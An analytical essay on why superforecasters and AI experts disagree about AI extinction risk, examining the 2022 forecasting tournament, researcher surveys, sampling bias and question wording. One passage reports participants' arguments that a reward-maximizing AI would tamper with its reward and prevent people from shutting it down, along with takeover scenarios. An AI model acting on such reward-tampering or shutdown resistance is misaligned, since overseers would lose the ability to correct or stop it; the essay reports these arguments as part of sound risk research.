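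They were more doubtful about AI seeking power. The organizers listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them by 2043. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to attain power. Power-seeking is a key step in Carlsmith's argument for existential risk, so it is a good candidate for a premise that only safety researchers hold. The survey did not sample safety researchers separately, so testing this would require asking them the same question.

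### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suggests that skeptics may not know the safety literature. In his sample, people who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

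Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs. Roughly 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them agreed with the statement about turning AIs off. If those 26 included all seven safety researchers, and none of the seven agreed, the share among the remaining 19 would be about 21%. That is still well below 41%, but the comparison is based on only about four people who agreed.

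People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better, but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Quite a few people must have met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves.

Concern could also lead to knowledge. Someone who starts to worry about AI will read about it and pick up the vocabulary, while a colleague who finds the subject far-fetched will not bother. A survey that measures knowledge and concern only once can't distinguish between the two explanations.

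Field's survey included an experiment to test whether reading a passage changed respondents' views. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages: Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of AI in the near future, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the passages had any effect. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing.

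This is mild evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments. It is only mild because 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a modest effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, and a short extract can't give someone knowledge of a research field.

Some written comments suggest a disagreement about how to reason, which more reading would not resolve. Two respondents complained that their passage naively extended a trend into the future, and one of them added that past trends can't be used to predict anything. Learning about more trends would not persuade someone who rejects forecasts based on trends.

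AI Impacts has evidence on the same question from more people. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave 5%, the same as the whole sample. The difference fits Field's theory, but people who had barely considered the subject were not dismissing the risk. Grace and colleagues also warn that people may think about AI a great deal because they are already concerned. Their breakdown for the separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes can't be used to test the theory, because two of their tables conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10%, while in the other the median for the same group was 5%.

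Machine learning researchers have their own version of the ignorance theory. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, though they were probably thinking of the public. Field's safety researchers knew less than the others about the harder parts of machine learning, so by his logic a critic could blame their concern on that. The reverse explanation, that worry affects what researchers learn, fits his data at least as well as his own. Choosing between the two would require following researchers for several years to see whether the knowledge or the worry comes first.

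### Surveys since 2025

More recent studies have mostly divided researchers in other ways. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth, in which AI systems build ever better successors at an accelerating pace.

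That is a real difference in a premise, but it is between employers. Companies and universities both employ safety researchers, and the participant list gives workplaces and job titles but doesn't show who works on safety. The company researchers may also have had better information, since they could see tools and models that outsiders could not. The sample leaned towards people already interested in the subject, because the interviewers searched for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and found ten participants through recommendations and contacts, some of them from a safety training program. In a broader 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for such an explosion was broadly correct.

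Two other recent surveys are even less suited to comparing the groups. Kestin and Soares surveyed only the audience of the Harvard talk, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives its main results for all 272 experts together. Those experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. These figures aren't directly comparable to the machine learning researchers' 5%, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

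## The 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters

Unlike survey respondents, experts and superforecasters in the XPT could question each other. They answered the same questions and then argued about them for months, which should have narrowed any gap between their forecasts that came only from missing information.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its design in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and his colleagues spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of the risk from AI had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament itself had four stages:

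1. Each person made forecasts in private.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from every field. They compared forecasts and revised their own.
3. The organizers merged the teams so that each contained both kinds of forecaster, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, but the two figures are almost certainly swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Everyone had to estimate the risks of catastrophe and extinction. The organizers also assigned each person a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as the cost of training the largest AI systems. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote about five million words.

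To reward persuasion, the organizers gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. For the short-run questions, they also set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030.

### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

A small bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, so for the long-run questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn money by predicting what other people will forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Philip Tetlock and co-authors, presents it as a way to have top forecasters predict each other's judgments.

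In the XPT, each person gave their own estimate and guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would each say. A forecaster might put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 10%, but guess 1% for the superforecasters and 4% for the experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so her guesses would score fairly well, and her own 10% would not count against her.

The method relies on forecasters not seeing the other group's answers, so that they have to guess them by working out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. It also depends on whose answers they are predicting. Karger pointed out that someone guessing a random New Yorker's view of a complicated subject might just say 50%.

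He and his co-authors had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon resolve. A third gave unpaid forecasts, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. But superforecasters' answers were a sensible target because they have a good record on short-run questions, and nobody knows whether their answers about extinction are a sensible target too.

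The organizers' published medians for the long-run questions are based mainly on participants' own estimates, which the tournament did not directly reward. Not all participants seem to have understood this. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, says in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that long-run forecasts scored better the closer they were to other participants' median. He worried that this rewarded groupthink and discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to put into words. If other participants read the rules as he did, some may have moved their own estimates towards the answer they expected everyone else to give.

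### What the groups believed in October 2022

The medians record what people thought at the end of the tournament, before ChatGPT came out. About 30 AI experts answered these questions.

| Outcome and deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
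| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio shrinks as the deadline gets later. This may partly reflect how loosely people use very small numbers, but it also fits a disagreement about timing. Judging by the medians, superforecasters placed 92% of the extinction risk up to 2100 in the second half of the century, compared with 63% for the experts. For catastrophe, superforecasters placed 66% of the risk in that half and experts placed 58%.

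The AI experts did not include the 15 participants who studied existential risk in general. These generalists were the closest the tournament had to a group of safety researchers. McCluskey notes that the AI experts and superforecasters moved somewhat closer together on AI risk during the tournament, whereas the generalists showed no clear pattern. A group of 15 is too small to give a precise median. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the top of the 95% confidence interval for the generalists' median on extinction from any cause was about five times the bottom, compared with about twice for the superforecasters.

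Experts and superforecasters both gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. Karger had thought that experts might be worse at handling small probabilities, until this agreement persuaded him otherwise. However, forecasters can look up a base rate for asteroids, so the result may only mean that the groups agree when there is data to settle the question.

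Nuclear war is a better comparison because there is no such data on it causing extinction. Nuclear experts gave a 0.5% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.07%. This sevenfold difference is almost as large as the eightfold difference on AI, although the AI gap is about six times as wide in percentage points. The reason superforecasters' estimates are seven or eight times lower than experts' may therefore have little to do with AI.

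Other evidence points to a more general premise. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. He acknowledged that the dangers could also be linked in reality, for instance if progress in AI makes biological weapons easier to develop. Another possibility he raised is that some people may be too pessimistic and others too optimistic.

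The groups agreed much more about how to allocate resources. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among several dangers, then the time of 100 new researchers, then $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the later survey superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second.

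People can reject the experts' estimate of AI risk and still accept their advice on where to put new money. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. They may also have believed that the world was already spending more on nuclear risk, which would make new money more useful for reducing AI risk.

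### How much of the gap comes from timelines

Superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive later than the AI experts did, which might explain why they saw less danger, but the gap was only a decade or so. Their median date for an AI with a long list of advanced capabilities was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts. They expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, while the experts expected this by 2038.

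The groups were much further apart on whether AI would transform the economy. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. Karger explained the gap by saying that someone can expect very capable machines and also expect businesses and governments to adopt them in a slow, controlled way.

The organizers tested the role of timelines more directly in a follow-up survey, which asked how likely extinction would be if powerful AI arrived by 2070. The survey defined arrival in two ways. The first was AGI, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or AI with an equally large effect on the world. The second was transformative growth, meaning a year in which the world economy was more than 15% larger than in any previous year.

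| Question | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

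The first row differs from the tournament's main results because it covers only people who answered the follow-up survey.

Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive seems to explain some of the gap between the groups' forecasts, but not all of it. If it explained the whole gap, the groups should agree once they assume that such AI has arrived. Under that assumption, the ratio between their forecasts does fall, from 9 to 6 given AGI and to 3 given transformative growth. But the gap in percentage points grows, from about 1.8 to 5 given AGI and to 2 given transformative growth, which suggests doubts about the danger rather than the timing.

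The follow-up survey's looser wording, which covered extinction from any cause, could account for much of this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate in the tournament of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts in all fields. Superforecasters and AI experts gave the same figures when they assumed AGI by 2070. Perhaps the assumption barely affected their answers, and the estimates rose because AI no longer had to be the cause. The match could be a coincidence, especially as the tournament's 6% includes experts on other subjects, but we can't tell from these answers whether the wording or the assumption raised the estimates.

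The small number of AI experts is also a problem. With 23 answers, the median is the 12th, and people tend to answer in round numbers, so one or two different respondents could move it from 3% to 5%. Two more experts answered the conditional questions than the unconditional one. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some people answered before ChatGPT existed and others after trying it.

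Forecasts also depend on what counts as "arrival". In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the AI with the long list of capabilities would exist by 2060, but in the follow-up survey they gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Apparently they expected impressive systems that would still fall short of replacing human labor. The groups were fairly close on when machines will pass certain tests, but not on when machines will change the world, and a debate about "timelines" could be about either.

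### The arguments they wrote down

Each team summarized its members' arguments. Hadshar found that the discussions of AI centered on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people.

On the first question, skeptics said that AI researchers had a poor record of predicting their own progress and that current methods might need another breakthrough. One team expected attacks on AI systems by criminals, protesters and hostile governments to slow development. More worried participants pointed to abilities that had appeared without anyone training for them, such as simple arithmetic in GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

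On the second question, skeptics emphasized logistics. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand live in uncontacted tribes, twice the 5,000 survivors that the definition of extinction allowed. One team argued that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. Another team expected the armed forces of several nuclear powers to fight back.

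The worried side replied that an AI wouldn't need to hunt anyone. It might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet to suit its servers, or invent weapons nobody has thought of. In one team's scenario, a military cyberweapon learns to improve itself and starts a nuclear war to prove that it works outside a test.

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about whether AI will kill even a tenth of humanity, and less about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median 2100 forecast for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Medians don't divide exactly, but the two figures are close. The difficulty of killing nearly everyone, which one team called perhaps the most common argument against extinction, therefore explains little of the gap between the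 groups. If superforecasters relied on that argument and experts did not, they should disagree most about how often a catastrophe would end in extinction.

The teams also argued about whether an AI would have any reason to harm people. One team's AI expert argued that an AI trained to maximize a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. If people noticed, they would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down. The AI would foresee this and would have to stop them to protect its reward. Skeptics answered that machines were unlikely to have ill intent, that an AI would more likely want to control people than destroy them, and that it could find far more resources in space than on Earth.

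This argument depends on an AI being able to prevent a shutdown, the same premise that most clearly divided Field's safety researchers from his academics. Many skeptics in the tournament seem to have rejected an earlier step, that people would give an AI control of critical systems. They also expected governments to regulate AI successfully. The worried side thought that AI's efficiency would be too tempting and that one careless developer might be enough. Karger concluded that people agreed fairly well about capabilities and disagreed mainly about whether regulators would step in and whether progress would bring danger.

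An assumption about how society will react is a good candidate for one that only one group holds, and it would help explain why the nuclear estimates differ by about the same factor. The written summaries can't confirm this because they record which arguments came up in mixed teams, but not how many people relied on each argument or which group those people belonged to.

### Why so few minds changed

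Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. That halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their median, since the superforecasters' median moved away from the experts'.

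Karger didn't put much weight on this change. It was statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent of each other, and he thought that news during those months could have affected the experts too. Also, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so the early and late medians may partly describe different people. Karger called this a big problem for measuring changes of mind, although he believed that those who left would not have changed their views much.

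In their journal article, Karger and colleagues explain the stalemate by bounded rationality, the idea that people reason with limited effort and take shortcuts. Participants who weighed all the evidence methodically should have learned from each other. But forecasters won't face the embarrassment of being proven wrong about 2100, so they can look for evidence that supports what they already think. As evidence for this explanation, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This group also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

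The first piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous around 2050 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. Karger made much the same point to Rodriguez and Harris, saying that the start of an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a flat line. The second piece is better evidence of a bias, but may point to a different one. People commonly assume that others think as they do, which is easy to assume when all of one's colleagues worry about AI. Neither finding explains why the skeptics didn't change their views.

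The blogger Scott Alexander blamed the participants' lack of preparation. He suspected that many of them, possibly including some of the AI experts, had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, gives a similar account. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. The discussion covered 59 questions, but he would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He says the useful discussion was mostly over after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

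McCluskey also writes that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he could not change their minds about this. They had a base rate to support them, since people had spent 75 years predicting that human-level machines were about 30 years away. They also recalled that the internet had added less to economic growth than its enthusiasts expected. McCluskey thought AI had gone from overhyped to underhyped, but in 2022 he had little evidence he could put into words. His main success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how a machine could understand causes. He pointed this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, which made the problem look solvable. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was really about how powerful AI would become this century.

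Some people did change their minds, often about what a question meant. McCluskey was most surprised when someone suggested that an alien invasion would count as a cause of extinction outside human control. The organizers agreed, and he raised his estimate from 0.01% to 2%. An expert who commented on his post recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by correcting misreadings of the questions.

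Karger, who followed the debate as it happened, said that some exchanges were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one type of exchange, an expert would base a forecast on Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the two would make no further progress. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained about the format. One had often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. The same participant never felt any connection with their teammates, who numbered about a dozen and mostly used anonymous usernames.

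The tournament's format and the lack of preparation don't seem to fully explain the disagreement, because the two sides also converged very little in a longer and better organized debate in 2023, where participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone. The tournament's flaws probably prevented some people from learning things that would have shifted their views, but more hours might not resolve the disagreement over how to treat a history of hype. Both sides knew that earlier predictions had failed, but they disagreed about whether those failures were a guide to the next prediction.

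### Why people who predicted others well saw less danger

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar compares the best fifth of each group with the group as a whole:

| | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
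| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

The best AI experts thus gave a lower chance of extinction than the typical superforecaster. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. Hadshar mentions evidence that the two skills go together for short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they do over many decades.

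The pattern could also arise without any such skill. Part of the score came from predicting the superforecasters' answers, and their median for extinction was 0.38%. If people assume that others think roughly as they do, someone who believes 0.3% will predict that median better than someone who believes 20%, even if the true risk is 20%. The most worried participants overestimated other people's worry, which fits this explanation well. It could also explain the five experts with low risk estimates, who would have ranked at the top partly because their own views resembled the superforecasters'.

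Hadshar cautions that superforecasters as a group did better than experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have known what their friends would say. The Forecasting Research Institute later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on events in the first few years after the tournament.

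## Sampling, wording and spread within groups as rival explanations

By the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. An unstated assumption could explain this gap, or the organizers may have recruited unusual experts or worded the question in a way that affected the groups differently. The members of each group may also disagree so much that it makes little sense to say what "the experts" or "the superforecasters" assume.

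### Who took part

Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organizers wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks, asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and chose the experts from about 500 applicants. He called the result "in many ways a convenience sample". Many people in the effective altruism community were already worried about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

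The meetup figures alone are compatible with selection explaining nearly all of the gap or none of it, as a rough calculation shows. The 42% covers experts on every subject, but if it also held for the 29 AI experts, about 12 of them had been to a meetup. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' estimates ran from about 0.1% to near certainty, spread fairly evenly on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by ten. In the most extreme case, where the 12 attendees gave the 12 highest estimates, the median of the other 17 would be about 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the attendees answered like everyone else, leaving them out would not change the median.

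The nuclear war forecasts count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which experts just repeated what effective altruists tend to believe. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement noted that Toby Ord, a prominent effective altruist, had put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. The tournament's nuclear experts gave about five times that probability for extinction alone, which is a narrower outcome. But they may have had fewer ties to effective altruism than the AI experts did.

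Another reader suggested a broader kind of selection. Superforecasters already spend their free time on forecasting tournaments, but joining one for four months is strange for an expert, and half of the experts dropped out. Those who signed up may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the possibility that humanity could die out this century. The same reader guessed that the most worried participants would score higher on neuroticism, a personality trait that goes with seeing the world as dangerous. This would fit the finding that people who worried about AI also worried about nuclear weapons and pandemics. The organizers could test this guess by giving participants a personality questionnaire.

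Superforecasters are also a selected group, so their low estimates of AI risk may be typical of one community of good forecasters rather than of good forecasters in general. A third reader noted that some forecasters who had done well in Scott Alexander's annual prediction contests, including a group called Samotsvety, thought AI was more dangerous than the average superforecaster did. The reader warned that there were few such cases and that community ties could also explain them.

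Surveys have a related problem, because worried people may be more likely to reply. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. If a quarter of them reply, but only 11% of the others do, the response rate is about 15%, as it was in the 2023 survey of machine learning researchers. Worried people would then make up about half of the replies, though they are only 30% of the researchers. The organizers of that survey chose not to mention risk in the invitation, which makes this bias less likely. For an earlier round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they also looked up the citation counts and seniority of people who replied and people who did not. That could show whether senior researchers were missing, but not whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

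Premises would still matter even if selection were strong. Someone who believes that people could not switch off a dangerous AI has more reason to go into safety research than someone who finds the idea silly. The premise will then be common among safety researchers and rare in other professions, so it will still be specific to a group.

Selection does affect how strongly the group's agreement supports the premise. If ten people came to believe the premise through their research, their agreement gives an outsider reason to take it seriously. It gives very little reason if all ten already believed the premise at nineteen and chose their careers because of it.

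Selection into a study, unlike selection into a profession, can lead researchers to attribute a real premise to the wrong group. If the effective altruists among the AI experts pulled up the median, the premise behind the high estimates may be theirs and not one that most AI experts hold.

### Percentages, odds and rare events

The most dramatic evidence of how question format affects answers comes from members of the public. Karger and his colleagues recruited several hundred people through the online survey platform Prolific and asked them about the same risks. The median estimates for 2100 were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

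The organizers then showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, including some very rare ones, and asked again, this time for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, a 750,000-fold drop, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The organizers had given no new information about what might cause extinction.

It is unclear which answers were closer to what people believed. When the organizers repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number available. They may have wanted to give the lowest answer allowed rather than a particular probability. But people can also misuse percentages. Karger recalled Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, saying on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction and putting the chance at about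 15%.

Examples of rare events can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure was around 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate, so examples do not always push estimates towards zero.

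Karger said in September 2024 that his team had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less than the public. Most of the experts already had views about the risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous, and imagined estimates falling by a factor of 1,000 among superforecasters and 10,000 among experts. The effect on the gap would be as follows:

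| | Median in percentages | Imagined drop | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1,000-fold | 0.00038% |
| AI experts | 3% | 10,000-fold | 0.0003% |

The experts would end up slightly less worried than the superforecasters. These drops are invented, but they show that the comparison depends on whether the format affects one group more than the other. If both medians fell by a factor of 1,000, the experts' would still be eight times the superforecasters', although both groups would consider the risk tiny.

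As in the 2023 survey, machine learning researchers' answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* depended on whether the organizers asked for a year or a probability. The format affected every prediction question, and had done so in pilot studies too. The organizers averaged the two sets of answers, which is sensible when describing one group, but two groups' averages are comparable only if both answered the same mix of formats. The experiment concerned dates, so it can't show how much the format would change experts' estimates of very small probabilities.

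There is even less evidence about superforecasters. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, so they were willing to write very small numbers as percentages. But the public also gave a very small median for 2030, 0.001%, and still changed its answer for 2100 from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The earlier estimates in the background notes, several of them 5%, could also have influenced the forecasts. Both groups saw the same estimates, so these could have created a gap only if one group relied on them more, and they may have narrowed it. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others treated 10% as the most alarming answer they could respectably give.

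After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute began studying better ways to ask about small probabilities, and by 2024 Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading an experiment on this. Researchers can test question formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. In the first few hundred responses, some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger was not sure this would hold up. Even if it does, a format that works for lightning may not work for AI, where there is no record to check the answers against.

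### How far apart members of one group are

The superforecasters disagreed far more than their median suggests. Excluding those who answered exactly zero, their highest estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest.

A range depends only on the highest and lowest forecasts, so one extreme forecast can make it enormous. But at least a tenth of the superforecasters put the risk at 0.00002% (1 in 5 million) or lower. The group's median was 19,000 times higher than that, while the gap between the groups was eightfold.

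Some of this spread probably comes from forecasters using tiny numbers loosely rather than from real disagreement. Some forecasters were also careless, and one participant remembered people who rated an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050. Spread was greater for earlier deadlines, when the probabilities were smaller. The AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The estimates for 2100 from the 15 people who studied existential risk in general covered only one or two, so if any group in the tournament shared a premise about AI, it was probably this one.

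The spread looks large even without extreme individuals. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares participants who were good and bad at predicting what others would forecast. For human extinction from any cause by 2100, their estimates were:

| | Superforecasters | Experts in all fields |
|---|---|---|
| Best fifth at predicting others | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Median of the whole group | 1% | 6% |
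| Worst fifth at predicting others | 7% | 32% |

As with the AI forecasts, people who were better at predicting others' answers worried less. The best fifth of the experts on this measure gave almost the same estimate as the typical superforecaster, while the worst fifth of the superforecasters gave a higher estimate than the typical expert. There were also plenty of worried superforecasters and unworried experts.

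Medians can differ widely even when two groups have nearly the same mix of views. Suppose each group has 100 members. In group A, 55 think people will always be able to switch off a dangerous AI and put the risk at 0.1%, while the other 45 doubt it and put the risk at 10%. In group B, the numbers are reversed. The median is 0.1% in group A and 10% in group B, a hundredfold gap, although 90 members of each group could be paired with someone in the other who holds the same view.

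Most of group A assumes that AI can be switched off and most of group B does not, so this counts as a group-specific premise. But 45 people in group A don't assume it, and a reader who saw only the medians might attribute it to the whole group. The example also shows how spread within a group can make its median depend more on who was recruited. If recruiters had replaced six of group A's believers with doubters, its median would have jumped to 10%. Real estimates don't fall into two distinct clusters, so replacing a few participants would usually move a median less.

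Wide disagreement within each group doesn't mean that the difference between the medians is due to chance. Readers of the announcement wondered how the medians could have such narrow confidence intervals when people disagreed so much. One explained that the uncertainty of a median depends on how many people answered and how closely their answers cluster near the middle. Extreme answers at either end don't affect it. A large group can therefore have a precise median even if its answers vary widely, although this is less reassuring for 29 AI experts than for 88 superforecasters.

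Outside reviewers raised several of these problems. In 2024, The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* about the tournament. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of the feedback with the later journal article, quotes criticisms from the evaluation summary, including that the confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty and that the organizers had performed no statistical inference. It also quotes questions about whether the choice of experts was reasonable and whether earlier forecasts had anchored participants. These quotations are secondhand. Relying on the same AI comparison, The Unjournal commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that the article had not adopted several major suggestions, such as further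 statistical inference, but acknowledged that those changes might not have been warranted.

### Studies that could separate the explanations

To test for selection into a study, organizers could invite people at random from a list, such as the authors at a large conference, and pay enough for people with no special interest in the end of the world to accept. The reader who suspected a personality effect proposed another comparison group of academics and doctoral students in unrelated fields whose time is about as valuable as the experts'. If those who took part also gave high estimates, willingness to join would look like a better explanation than expertise. Random invitations can't show why people chose their professions. To learn that, researchers would have to ask students about AI before they choose a career and follow them for years.

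Reweighting would take less work, because it uses answers that organizers already have. Suppose 80% of the experts who attended a meetup put the risk above 1%, compared with 50% of the other experts. If attendees make up 42% of the expert sample, about 63% of all the experts would be above 1%. Weighting attendees down to 9%, their share among superforecasters, would lower this to about 53%. If 35% of superforecasters were above 1%, the gap between the groups would shrink from 28 points to 18.

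Reweighting would count someone who went to one meetup out of curiosity the same as someone who organizes them. If people attend because they already believe that AI is dangerous, it would also remove some of the difference in premises that the researchers wanted to find. A smaller gap after reweighting would show that affiliation and worry are correlated, but not which came first.

To test the effect of wording, organizers could randomly assign question formats within each group. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes close to this design, since AI researchers and members of the public each gave either dates or probabilities. A test on extinction would need four versions, because the public experiment introduced both odds and examples of rare events at once. One reader of the announcement suggested pairing percentages with rare events, such as death by lightning, and odds with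 common ones, such as a coin landing tails. Adding percentages with common events and odds with rare ones would show how much each change matters. But dividing the tournament's 29 AI experts among four versions would leave about seven for each, so a useful study would need hundreds of experts.

To account for spread within groups, organizers could ask everyone about the suspected premise as well as the risk, then compare members of different groups who agree about the premise. If doubts about switching off a dangerous AI explain the gap, superforecasters and AI experts who share those doubts should give similar estimates. If the experts' estimates are still eight times as high, something else must explain the gap.

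## The 2023 search for questions that would settle the dispute

In the 2022 tournament the organizers chose the questions, and months of argument about them changed few minds. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find the questions themselves. They looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their own estimates of the risk by 2100. If the two sides disagreed because of a premise about the near future, learning the answer to a question that tested it should bring their estimates closer together.

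### Eleven people on each side

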